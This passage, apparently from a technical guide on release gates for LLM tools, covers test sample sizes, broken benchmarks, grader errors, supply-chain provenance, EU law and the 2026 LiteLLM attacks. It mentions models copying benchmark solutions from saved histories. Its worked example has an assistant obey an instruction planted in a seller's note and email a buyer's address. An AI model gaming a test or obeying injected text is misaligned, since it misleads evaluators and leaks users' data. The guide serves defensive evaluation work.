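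- Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python.
- Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in an extra layer of data.
- Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 failed tasks that involved processing a list of items.
- Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet added explanations after an instruction to return only code.

Many of these changes would break a program that reads the model's output, even if a person found the answer clear. For example, a program that expects a top-level list may stop working when the list arrives inside another object. A general coding benchmark might not test for this.

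The trial also found a possible case of behavioural drift. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day but failed a test for safe encoding the next, while Sonnet 4.5 gave stable results on both days. Chishti and colleagues suggest that the provider had changed something without announcing it. Chance could also explain the difference, since some prompts in the trial passed on one run and failed on another with no known change.

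The researchers describe the work as exploratory. It shows that a small team can find relevant regressions this way, but not how often the method would miss one. They wrote the prompts by hand around failures they already expected and had no measure of how much of the models' behaviour the prompts covered. The website did not give exact model versions. The paper reports no pass rates for the three groups, so readers can't tell how large the differences were.

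Three to five runs per prompt are also too few to find occasional failures. A model that fails a prompt 20% of the time has about a 33% chance of passing five runs in a row. Chishti and colleagues say they chose their thresholds by intuition, and leave open how many runs a team needs and how to set a threshold that allows for chance.

### How many cases are enough?

Suppose the help-desk team requires the assistant to pass at least 19 of 20 test cases, or 95%, but the assistant's true pass rate (the share it would pass over an endless supply of similar cases) is only 90%. If the cases are independent, the assistant has about a 12% chance of passing all 20 (0.9²⁰) and about a 27% chance of passing exactly 19 (20 × 0.9¹⁹ × 0.1). It therefore has about a 39% chance of meeting the requirement, even though it fails twice as often as the team meant to allow.

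The same calculation gives the other results in this table.

| True pass rate | Chance of passing at least 19 of 20 | Chance of passing at least 190 of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 39% | 1% |
| 95% | 74% | 58% |
| 97% | 88% | 96% |

With 20 cases, the gate wrongly admits the 90% tool 39% of the time and blocks the 95% tool, which meets the requirement, 26% of the time. With 200 cases, it admits the 90% tool only about 1% of the time.

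Running more cases doesn't help a tool whose true pass rate is exactly at the threshold. The 95% tool should fail about 10 of 200 cases on average, which is the most the gate allows, so an 11th failure blocks it. If the team wants to admit 95% tools reliably and can tolerate somewhat worse ones, it should set the threshold below the rate it expects from a good version. It should do this before testing, not after a disappointing score.

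Anthropic's 20 to 50 tasks can still be enough early in development, when one change to the assistant may move the score by 30 points. The release gate has to detect smaller differences, so it needs more cases.

A perfect score leaves some doubt too. If the assistant leaked data in 1% of conversations, the chance of seeing no leak in 300 independent test runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the leak rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. When no run fails, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives roughly this upper limit. By the exact calculation, 25 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 11%, so a threshold of "0% violations" means little unless the number of tests is also specified.

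A team would need about 3,000 runs without a leak to show that the leak rate is below 0.1%. In Maiorano's case study, each extra test added about six seconds, so 3,000 similar tests run one after another would take around five hours. The team could run a short set of tests after every change and the long set only on release candidates.

Whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable depends partly on who controls the attempts. Staff can correct the 1% of tickets that have a missing field, but an attacker whose prompt injection works 1% of the time can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and after 300 tries it reaches 95%. An attacker who adapts to each refusal may do better, so the team also needs to limit what a successful injection can do.

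These figures assume that the runs are independent. Running 60 questions five times each produces 300 results, but less evidence than 300 different questions would. If the assistant always gives the same answer to a given question, the four repeats add nothing, and 60 questions without a failure only rule out a failure rate above about 5%. The team should first add more distinct questions, and use repeats to measure consistency.

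NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft guide for organisations that develop, deploy or independently test AI. The guide includes a section on analysing results. A separate NIST report, AI 800-3, applied generalised linear mixed models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. These statistical models can separate differences between questions from variation between runs. NIST found that they often measured the uncertainty in a score more precisely than current methods. A small team could start more simply by publishing the number of questions and runs beside every percentage.

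A larger sample does not make up for unrealistic test cases. If all 300 test questions are in careful English but many employees write in Spanish or use abbreviations, the result applies only to questions like those in the test.

### When the test itself is wrong

A faulty test can fail a good answer or pass a bad one every time, and repeating the test won't correct the error. Even widely used benchmarks can contain many faulty tests. SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, gives an AI agent a task from a real software project and runs tests on the code the agent writes. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended it as a replacement for the older SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July after an audit, which it describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

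The audit covered the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. For OpenAI's first review of the flagged tasks, AI agents investigated each one and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) to be broken. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and based on their verdicts 249 (34.1%) were broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

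Most of the broken tasks had one of four faults:

- Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so they rejected working code.
- Some instructions left out a requirement that the hidden tests enforced and that nobody could reasonably have guessed.
- Some tests checked too little, so they accepted incomplete work.
- Some instructions were misleading or contradicted the tests.

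These faults push scores in both directions, so adding 30 points would not correct a score. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, an 80.3% score must include passes on broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of those passes may have come from tests that checked too little, and others from copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' saved histories.

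More tasks could be broken, because the engineers reviewed only those the filter had flagged. OpenAI's own models are ranked on the benchmark, so outside confirmation is useful. An independent audit of the full set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, classified 15–24% of the tasks as unsolvable. That figure is lower partly because it excludes tasks that are too easy to pass.

Small private test sets can have the same problems. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. A researcher then found unclear tasks, tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed these faults and gave the model a less restrictive program to work in, the score rose to 95%. The test faults don't explain the whole increase, since the program also changed, but a gate that used the first score would have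 rejected a capable model.

The help-desk team can check each case by submitting a correct answer, which should pass, and a deliberately wrong one, which should fail. The wrong answer catches tests that check too little, which a correct answer alone would miss. Anthropic also recommends reading the full records of many runs. The team should read passes as well as failures. If it corrects only the cases that unfairly failed the assistant, every correction will raise the score and the unfair passes will remain. After correcting a case, the team should test both the old and new versions again.

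### How often model graders are wrong

The help-desk team will probably use a language model to grade open-ended answers, because no program can recognise every correct explanation of a printer fault. Even a grader that agrees with people most of the time can change the decision. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model's grades agreed with human grades on 88.3% of answers to legal questions.

| | People marked it correct | People marked it incorrect |
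|---|---|---|
| **Model marked it correct** | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| **Model marked it incorrect** | 10.8% | 27.1% |

Human graders accepted 72.0% of the answers, while the model grader accepted 62.1%. With a threshold of 70%, the tool would have passed on the human grades but failed on the model's. The model often rejected answers that were accurate but left out some detail.

Other graders give scores that are too high. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had models judge whether passages were relevant to a search, and they overrated relevance far more often than they underrated it. The help-desk team would face this problem if it used a model to check whether the assistant had found the right page of the manual. The models' confidence was almost always high, whether or not their judgments were right, so it was little help in finding the mistakes.

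Models can also differ in which kind of error they make more often. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests whether models can recognise answers that violate human rights, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, while ChatGPT did the opposite. With one set of instructions, Fanar missed about 20 violations for every false alarm. Adding worked examples reduced this to about five. Fanar's own safety filter also refused to judge many of the harmful answers. A gate should treat these refusals as missing evidence, not as passes.

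Missed violations are especially serious in tests of attacks. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested graders that classify whether an attack on a model succeeded. Three general-purpose language models detected only 6–65% of the successful attacks, although 81–94% of the attacks they flagged as successful had in fact succeeded. A classifier trained for the task detected 97.4% of the successful attacks, and 83.5% of those it flagged had succeeded.

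A tool could meet a threshold of "no successful attacks" only because the weakest of those graders missed the attacks that succeeded. If ten attacks succeeded and the grader had a 6% chance of detecting each one, it would miss all ten about 54% of the time. For the help-desk assistant, a program that checks whether an injected instruction caused a forbidden tool call avoids this problem, because it doesn't have to interpret the answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that safety graders become less reliable when the type of attack or the model under test changes, so a team should recheck its grader after either change.

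Adding more model graders and taking a majority vote helps less than it might seem, because a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the graders share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined how three language models had graded 84 cases that one automatic grader got confidently wrong. Of their 252 verdicts, 218 repeated the error, compared with about 121 expected by chance. On one of the test sets, ELLIPSE, however, the models repeated slightly fewer errors than expected.

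A grader may also lack the information it needs. Maiorano asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge 60 of the marketing assistant's answers and compared its verdicts with the gate's. Gemini accepted 13 of the 20 answers that the gate had rejected. The gate had rejected most of those 13 because they were too slow or had taken the wrong route through the system, which Gemini couldn't tell from the text. Gemini also rejected nine of the 40 answers that the gate had accepted, for faults such as cut-off text and invented product features. The gate's high task-success scores therefore included some poor answers.

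The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking an automatic grader against human judgements on a representative sample. The help-desk team should make sure the sample contains enough bad answers. If only two of 100 answers are bad, a grader that accepts everything will match the human judgements 98% of the time. The team would see this problem if it reported separately how many good answers the grader rejects and how many bad ones it accepts.

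Human graders also disagree. Two people graded the same 60 answers in Maiorano's study and agreed on 83.3% of them. Both accepted most answers, so they would have agreed on about 74% by chance. Their kappa was only 0.36, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The help-desk team could ask its graders to discuss the answers they disagree on and rewrite any unclear rule before giving it to a model. Anthropic suggests having the model grade each quality separately and letting it answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, so that a person can decide those cases.

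## How are all the checks combined into one decision about the whole tool?

The gate's decision on the whole tool should be the most severe result among its checks. One blocked component blocks the release, and one component with missing evidence quarantines it. The gate also has to test how the components work together, because components that pass their own checks can still be unsafe or faulty in combination.

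### What a component's maker claims

Tan and colleagues propose a gate that checks each component separately before anyone uses it for training, fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) or deployment. Each component should come with signed claims about how its maker produced it and how to use it safely, and the gate checks the evidence for those claims before a decision.

Training claims identify the datasets, training code, packages, container image, main settings and hardware used to produce a model, and when the training run started and ended. Release claims concern safe use. The table lists the six release claims and how an adopter could use each.

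| Release claim | Example for a downloaded model | How an adopter could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, version and digest, sometimes with a signer | Compare the digest with the file |
| Format | The weights are in safetensors, not pickle | Inspect the file |
| Embedded code | The repository includes a custom loading script | Look for scripts that the publisher did not declare |
| Scan results | A malware scanner's findings and version | Run the scan again |
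| Test summary | Results of basic tests | Repeat some of the tests |
| Deployment needs | The model needs a graphics processor but no network access | Refuse any access the model does not need |

The publisher signs the claims and ties them to the file's digest. It uses in-toto for the training claims and CycloneDX (a common bill-of-materials format) for the release claims.

An adopter can check release claims more easily than training claims. The help-desk team can open a model file to see its format, but it can't repeat the training to confirm which datasets the publisher used. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that signed training records only move the adopter's trust from the file to the signer. Honest training claims are still useful after an incident, when a team needs to find every model trained on a bad dataset.

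If a publisher hasn't signed anything, the gate relies on safe loading and file scans, and quarantines the component if there is still too little evidence.

### An unsafe model goes through the gate

In Tan and colleagues' example of an unsigned model from a public hub, the gate works in these steps:

1. The team submits the model and its tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model reads. The release claims do not name a signer.
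2. The gate checks the format and finds that loading the model could run code.
3. A scanner extracts any embedded scripts and inspects them without loading the model.
4. The gate quarantines the model for lack of evidence. Its record lists the missing claims, the scanner's findings and possible remedies, such as a signature or a safer format.
5. If the organisation has monitoring software, it can load the model in a sandbox. If the model starts unexpected processes or tries to reach the network, the gate blocks it.

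The example doesn't cover a model that does nothing suspicious in the sandbox. The team should keep such a model in quarantine, because passing the sandbox test doesn't show who made the model or how.

Converting the model to safetensors would leave any backdoor in place. It would also change the file's digest, so claims tied to the old digest would no longer apply. The team would need to sign a new statement naming the original file and the conversion program. Another person could check that statement by repeating the conversion, which usually gives the same result.

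The gate is a proposal in a position paper and has no test results yet. Tan and colleagues plan to test it against three kinds of attack: a public package that replaces a private one of the same name, malicious model files from the MALHUG study, and models with backdoors. They would count an attack step as covered if it triggered at least one of the gate's rules.

The planned measurements of delay and false alarms also matter because a gate could achieve full coverage by quarantining every file. The researchers also plan to record how often people grant exceptions and how many quarantine records include what needs to be fixed.

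### Why an average can hide a failure

Suppose a team scores a release from 0 to 1 on three groups of checks. The release gets 0.98 for its packages, 0.95 for task success and 0.40 for resisting prompt injection. The team gives these scores weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the weighted average is:

(0.98 × 0.5) + (0.95 × 0.3) + (0.40 × 0.2) = 0.855

If the gate requires 0.80, the release passes even though it failed 60% of its prompt-injection tests. With the other scores unchanged, the injection score could fall as low as 0.125 and the release would still pass.

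Changing the weights would not solve the problem. If the team raised the weight for prompt injection to 0.3 and reduced the others in proportion, the total would fall just below 0.80, but a release with an injection score of 0.41 would still pass.

Accurate answers don't help a customer whose data an attacker has stolen. If the injection tests had a veto, failing them would stop the release regardless of the other scores.

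As with Scorecard's total, leaving out a missing result can raise the average. If the injection tests crashed, the other two scores would average about 0.97, so the gate should quarantine the release until someone has run the tests.

Vetoes can stop good releases too. Suppose a gate has 20 independent checks with a veto, and each wrongly fails a good release 2% of the time. The chance that at least one wrongly fails is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Staff who see this happen often may start looking for ways around the gate. The team should therefore use automatic blocks only for failures it would never accept, on checks that rarely raise false alarms. Other failures can send the release to a person for review.

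An average is still useful for choosing between versions that have passed every veto. Project-health scores, such as those from OpenSSF Scorecard, can also help with a choice. Rahman and colleagues describe a summit where none of the companies used Scorecard automatically when choosing packages. The practitioners found the scores helpful as context but thought they should not be used as a gate.

### How approved components make an unsafe tool

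Two tool servers can each pass review and still be dangerous together, for example if one reads customers' orders and the other sends email. A gate that checks each server separately would miss this because neither exceeds its permissions.

A team could combine the permissions listed in Tan and colleagues' release claims for all the tool's components, then check whether the tool can read private data, receive text written by outsiders, and send data out. If it can do all three, the team should remove one of these abilities or have a person approve each outgoing message.

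Components can also depend on each other in ways that no file records. Cesarano and Monperrus call these undeclared couplings. The table shows five of them and what may happen when someone changes only one side.

| Components that must match | Change that breaks the match | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter and base model | Someone loads the adapter on another version of the model | Unpredictable answers |
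| Retrieval index and embedding model | Someone upgrades the embedding model but keeps the old index | Less relevant passages, with no error |
| Prompt and output format | A new model arranges its output differently | Programs that read the output stop working |
| Guardrail and the model's refusals | A new model refuses requests in different words | The guardrail mishandles the refusals |
| Test threshold and the model's usual scores | A new model's scores follow a different pattern | The threshold no longer separates good versions from bad ones |

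A component can also change while keeping its name. A compressed copy of a model often has the same name as the original but can be less accurate, particularly on tasks that need precise numbers. Changing the serving settings can send requests to a different model version without altering any model file. The tests therefore have to use the same compressed file and settings that users will get.

Cesarano and Monperrus argue that AI systems need the equivalent of a lockfile for the whole assembly, which would list the exact version or digest of every component and the pairs that must match. A program could then reject an index built with a different embedding model, much as a package manager rejects incompatible packages.

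No standard tool does this yet, but a small team can do part of it. The help-desk team could save the embedding model's digest with each index it builds. The gate would then block any release whose embedding model didn't match the saved digest.

A hosted model is much harder to pin to one version in such a file. If the provider changes or withdraws the model, the team can restore its own old prompts and guardrails but not the model they were written for. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest contracts in which a provider commits to particular versions and signs a record of each one.

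### Four gaps in the AI supply chain

These couplings are part of a wider problem. Cesarano and Monperrus identify four properties that AI supply chains lack. The last column of the table lists suggestions for what a gate can do until those properties are in place.

| Property | What it would let people do | Why AI systems lack it | What a gate can do now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Confirm independently that a component is what its maker claims | A repeated training run gives different weights | Repeat the steps that give identical results, and test the model's behaviour |
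| Versioning | Identify, rebuild and restore an earlier version of the whole tool | Nobody records which components must match, and providers can withdraw hosted models | Record the full assembly and keep a fallback |
| Observability | Notice a change in behaviour and trace it to a component | A faulty component often returns plausible answers without an error | Require each answer's log entry to list the component versions that produced it |
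| Traceability | Find everything that went into a component and everything made from it | A model can come from several datasets and models, with incomplete records | Require a list of known datasets and parent models |

The first row reflects the approach to verification that Cesarano and Monperrus consider most practical, which is to split the making of a model into separate steps. Steps such as preparing data or compressing a finished model can give identical results each time, so an outsider can check them by comparing digests. Only the training step would then depend on a signed record.

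One example of the observability gap is a search-based assistant whose answers get worse over two weeks, while its team rebuilds the index with a new embedding model, tightens a guardrail and edits the system prompt. The monitoring screens look normal because they show only speed and error rates. If the logs don't record the component versions behind each answer, the team can't tell which change caused the problem. A release gate can make the cause easier to find by admitting such changes separately.

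Their example for traceability is LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion images and captions. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than 1,000 instances of child sexual abuse material in it. The Observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible. No software linked the dataset to the models trained on it, so nobody could list those models automatically. A team that had recorded which datasets it knew its models used could at least have searched its own records.

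The record also needs to include the gate's rules. If a team lowers a threshold from 95% to 90%, a different model may reach users even though nobody changed the data or code. An investigator would need to know who lowered the threshold, when and why.

Ordinary software doesn't fully have these properties either. The practitioners at Rahman and colleagues' summit said that reproducible builds, where the same source always gives the same file, are still very hard to achieve.

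Better technical records would not close all four gaps, because model makers have commercial and legal reasons to keep their training data and methods secret. Cesarano and Monperrus expect makers to disclose some of this information only under pressure from contracts or regulation.

### A worked example

In this invented example, an online marketplace has a support assistant that answers buyers' questions about their orders. Version 5 uses a newer hosted model, a new embedding model for searching the help articles, and an updated gateway package, which sends requests to the hosted model and holds the access key. An existing tool server looks up orders, and a new one sends email. The table shows the evidence that reaches the gate.

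| Part | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The team tested the dated version it will use; it cannot compute a digest | Admit |
| Gateway package | The digest and scans are fine, but provenance is missing and earlier versions had it | Quarantine |
| Embedding model | The file is in safetensors and its digest matches the publisher's | Admit |
| Retrieval index | Someone built it with the old embedding model | Block |
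| Order server | The tool definition matches the approved one, and its key can only read orders | Admit |
| Email server | A person approved the definition; it can send to any address | Admit |
| Assembled assistant | It answered 197 of 200 ordinary questions correctly, but 3 of 300 prompt-injection tests leaked a buyer's data | Block |

The gate blocks version 5, because "block" is the most severe result in the table.

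The leaks came from combining the two tool servers. The order server returns sellers' notes along with each order. In the three failed tests, the assistant followed an instruction in a seller's note and emailed the buyer's home address to the seller.

The team changes the email server so it can send messages only to the signed-in buyer's own address. This is safer than adding a warning to the prompt, because the limit applies whatever the model outputs. The team also rebuilds the index with the new embedding model.

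The gateway package is a harder case. Attackers are already exploiting a serious flaw in the old version, and an independent advisory lists the new version as the fix. Its maintainers say they published it by hand because their build service was down. The security lead compares the package with the public source code, reads the changes and finds nothing suspicious. She grants a 14-day exception that covers only the file with that digest.

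The gate then runs all the checks again on the corrected assembly. This time none of the 300 test injections succeeds, although the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%. The gate admits version 5 with one recorded exception.

The team agreed on the rules for exceptions before it tested version 5. The next table lists these rules and the changes that would reopen the gate.

| Rule | Who may grant an exception | Longest exception | What reopens the gate |
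|---|---|---|---|
| The team has tested this version of the hosted model | Security lead and product manager together | 7 days | A new version, new settings or a notice from the provider |
| The gateway package has the expected provenance | Security lead | 14 days | A new version or a new advisory |
| The index matches the embedding model | Nobody | None | A new embedding model or a rebuilt index |
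| Tool servers have only the permissions they need | Security lead and the owner of the data | 30 days | A changed definition, a new permission or another tool server |
| No test leaks a buyer's data | Nobody | None | Any change to the model, prompts, tools or index |

The product manager can't grant an exception alone, because she is responsible for meeting the release date. Nobody can grant one for a data leak or a mismatched index. The team can fix the index in an afternoon, so it has no good reason to release the assistant with the wrong one.

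The assistant will already be in use when the gateway exception expires, so the team has to decide in advance what happens on day 15. It might install a later version with provenance or switch to a different gateway. Renewing the exception each time would in effect drop the rule. If a rule produces many exceptions, it may be too strict, or staff may have found it easier to ask for an exception than to fix the problem.

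The size of a change determines how many tests to repeat. A rebuilt index needs the search and injection tests, since the assistant may now retrieve different text. A new hosted model needs the full scorecard because the prompts, guardrails and thresholds all depend on the model. The team also has to review the release decision again after some events outside its control, such as a new advisory for the gateway package.

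### What the law requires and what guidance recommends

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act creates legal duties for manufacturers of "products with digital elements", which include connected devices and software on the EU market. These duties can apply even if the manufacturer is based outside the EU or doesn't charge for its product.

The Act does not cover every LLM tool. Mondaq's *24-hour Reporting Deadline Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act Now In Effect* explains that it generally excludes standalone cloud services but covers online services that a product needs for one of its functions. The Act could therefore cover a phone app with a built-in assistant, even if the assistant runs on the maker's servers. It probably does not cover the help-desk assistant, because the company built it for its own staff and does not put it on the market.

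One group of duties has applied since 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting in their products, and severe security incidents. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month of the 72-hour notification for a severe incident. Failing to report can lead to a penalty of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

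Manufacturers report actively exploited vulnerabilities through a single EU website. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that the site does not accept automatic reports yet, so a person has to fill in the form. A gate's records would help that person quickly find which releases contain the vulnerable component.

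The Act's main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Several of them concern the evidence that a release gate collects. Manufacturers must:

- take due care that third-party components, including free open-source ones, do not make the product insecure;
- release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities;
- draw up a bill of materials that covers at least the direct dependencies;
- test and review the product's security regularly;
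- tell a component's maintainer about any vulnerability they find in it, and share the fix if they write one.

Manufacturers don't have to give users the bill of materials, so an adopter may need to ask for it in a contract. The Act sets no minimum score for accurate answers or resistance to prompt injection. A product that meets the Act's requirements can count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's separate AI Act, but not that law's accuracy and robustness requirements.

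Products already on the market before 11 December 2027 have to meet the main requirements only if their makers substantially modify them after that date. The reporting duties apply to older products regardless. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) quotes the definition of a substantial modification as a change that affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or alters its intended purpose. Replacing the model in an LLM tool could count if it had either effect, so the maker should record its reasoning when it replaces the model.

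The first of more than 30 standards came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. That standard sets out general principles, and later, more detailed ones will cover particular types of product.

Government guidance goes further than the Act in places, but it is only advice. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with 17 partner agencies, recommends listing transitive dependencies as well as direct ones, including a digest for each component, and producing a new bill of materials for each new version of the software. If information is missing, the supplier should state whether it is unknown or withheld. An adopter could quarantine the component in both cases but ask the supplier different questions, since a supplier can reveal withheld information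 under a confidentiality agreement.

CISA also describes machine-readable advisories in which a supplier states whether a known vulnerability affects its product. These could reduce false alarms about vulnerable code that the product never runs, if the adopter trusts the supplier's judgement.

For AI systems, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has published recommended contents for an AIBOM, which is used alongside an ordinary SBOM. These contents include the model's lineage and the origin and sensitivity of its datasets, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA G7 partners in Europe and Asia release minimum elements* (2026). They also include protections against prompt injection. A list of protections doesn't show how well they work, so the gate still needs its own injection tests.

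NIST's SP 800-218A is also voluntary. It extends the agency's general guide to secure software development with practices for developing generative AI models, such as checking data for signs of tampering before training on it.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on application security, lists the supply chain among its ten major risks for LLM applications. It advises teams to vet their suppliers, keep an inventory of components and verify model files with signatures or digests.

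An early draft of an OWASP verification standard turns similar advice into checkable requirements. Its chapter *V7. Dependency and Component* has six, including a bill of materials, a process for installing security fixes and a scan of any unsafe PyTorch model. Teams with a private package registry should also make sure that an installer can't mistakenly fetch a public package with the same name as a private one. Only the requirement to get every third-party component from a trusted source applies at all three of the draft's security levels.

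## What would have stopped the two attacks on LiteLLM in 2026?

Holding each new release for a day would probably have kept the malicious versions of LiteLLM out of an adopter's tool in both March and October. Pinning an earlier version also worked both times. Checking the signature would not have helped in October, because the attacker had taken control of the pipeline that built and signed LiteLLM's genuine releases.

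### Why attackers want a gateway

LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program call more than 100 models in OpenAI's format. It comes as a Python library and as a proxy, a server between a company's applications and its model providers. If the help-desk company ran the proxy, the assistant would send each question there. The proxy would add the provider's API key, forward the request and record the cost. The company could then switch providers without rewriting the assistant.

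The proxy needs to hold the keys to do this. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on the Korean PyTorch users' forum, explains that the proxy keeps its providers' keys in a database, so a break-in on one server exposes every model account behind it. Similarly, Sonatype researchers say in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) that an attacker who compromises the gateway can collect these secrets without breaking into any of the providers.

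The cloud security company Wiz found LiteLLM in 36% of the cloud environments it has data on (*Three's a Crowd*, 2026). Many of those copies were installed as transitive dependencies of agent frameworks and tool servers, so a team can have LiteLLM without having chosen it.

Criminals can immediately use stolen model keys to run AI services at the victim's expense, a practice called LLMjacking. This may not have been the motive in March, since Trend Micro concludes that the campaign did not specifically target AI and reached LiteLLM through the tools its developers used. But the October attacker searched LiteLLM's internal systems mainly for keys to model providers.

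### March: a stolen token and a direct upload

The March attack began with Trivy, a program from Aqua Security that searches software for known vulnerabilities. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its build pipeline.

Aqua had disclosed an earlier breach on March 1 and replaced its credentials, but over several days instead of all at once. Aqua later said the attacker could have used an old credential that still worked to steal the new ones. On March 19, a criminal group called TeamPCP used its access to spread a malicious version of Trivy.

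It did this partly by rewriting version tags in the repository of trivy-action, which runs Trivy inside GitHub workflows. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that the tags then pointed to the malicious release. A project that referred to one of those tags could receive new code without changing its own files.

LiteLLM got Trivy by a different route. Its scanning script installed the newest version in Aqua's package repository, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, and the pipeline did not verify the program's integrity. The malicious Trivy then copied the pipeline's credentials. These included a token for publishing on PyPI, according to an incident report from PyPI's security team cited in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*.

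On March 24, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI. They bypassed LiteLLM's normal release process, and neither version had a matching release on GitHub.

Version 1.82.7 contained malware in one of the proxy's main files, and the malware ran when a program imported that file. Version 1.82.8 also added a file ending in `.pth`. Python reads such files each time it starts, so the malware ran even if no program used LiteLLM. It collected cloud credentials, database passwords and keys for logging in to other machines, then encrypted them and sent them to a domain that contained LiteLLM's name but did not belong to the company.

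A mistake by the attackers exposed the malware in version 1.82.8. The malware started a second copy of Python, which read the `.pth` file and started the malware again, and the copies multiplied until the computer ran out of memory. Callum McMahon, a research scientist at FutureSearch, investigated after this happened on his machine. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* reports that the package crashed inside his code editor, Cursor.

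Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were up for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC before PyPI quarantined them. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (2026) says at least two hours. Integrity360's *when security scanners become the weapon* puts the quarantine at 13:38, which would mean almost three hours. LiteLLM advised anyone who had installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 to check their systems, so it is not safe to rule out an infection based on its 40-minute figure.

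According to Integrity360, the attackers also used automated accounts to flood the GitHub discussion where people were reporting the problem, then closed it with a hijacked maintainer account. An adopter who relied on the project's page for warnings could have found the report marked "not planned".

In August, the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung and Cisco. A link shows that some of the data concerned that company, but not that the attackers entered its systems.

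Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image (the container version of the proxy) were not affected, because the image's build instructions listed exact package versions and so did not install the malicious ones. People who had stayed on version 1.82.6 or earlier were also safe.

### What LiteLLM changed after March

LiteLLM paused its releases and hired Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, to help examine its build process. It also checked older releases by computing each file's digest, searching the file for traces of the malware and comparing its contents with the source code on GitHub. The 20 PyPI releases and 20 Docker images it lists as safe all matched their source.

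Releases resumed on March 30 with version 1.83.0, built by a new pipeline. The changes, as LiteLLM and IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* describe them, included the following:

- The pipeline ran builds in isolated environments and kept the release step separate.
- Releases went through a private repository and used PyPI's trusted publishing.
- LiteLLM signed its Docker images, and nobody could move an existing version tag to another image.
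- Only an account tied to one laptop in LiteLLM's office could approve a release.

These measures addressed the March attack fairly directly. With trusted publishing, the pipeline would have held no long-lived PyPI token for a malicious scanner to copy. Under the laptop rule, one stolen password should not be enough to publish a release.

### October: a malicious release from the genuine pipeline

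On October 21, LiteLLM's hardened pipeline published a malicious version, 1.107.0. The company's first updates suggested that the attacker had entered an internal LiteLLM server, perhaps through a recently patched flaw, and found engineers' GitHub tokens in its logs. Several news reports repeated this. LiteLLM withdrew parts of that explanation two days later, when Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, gave what the company calls its definitive account. The attack went through these steps:

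1. On May 27, someone at LiteLLM committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to the company's LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system in which AI agents propose changes to code.
2. The team noticed quickly, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation. It never revoked the master key.
3. On October 10, the attacker used the key to enter the platform and took a GitHub token from it. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave full control of every repository.
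4. The attacker added workflows to internal repositories that copied out the secrets available there. This produced the tokens of two engineers who could maintain the code.
5. The attacker proposed a change that would make the release repository fetch LiteLLM's source from somewhere else. Strict approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch the rules off and push it through.
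6. The pipeline then took its source from a lookalike repository, Berri-AI/litellm. The real one is BerriAI/litellm, without the first hyphen.
7. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

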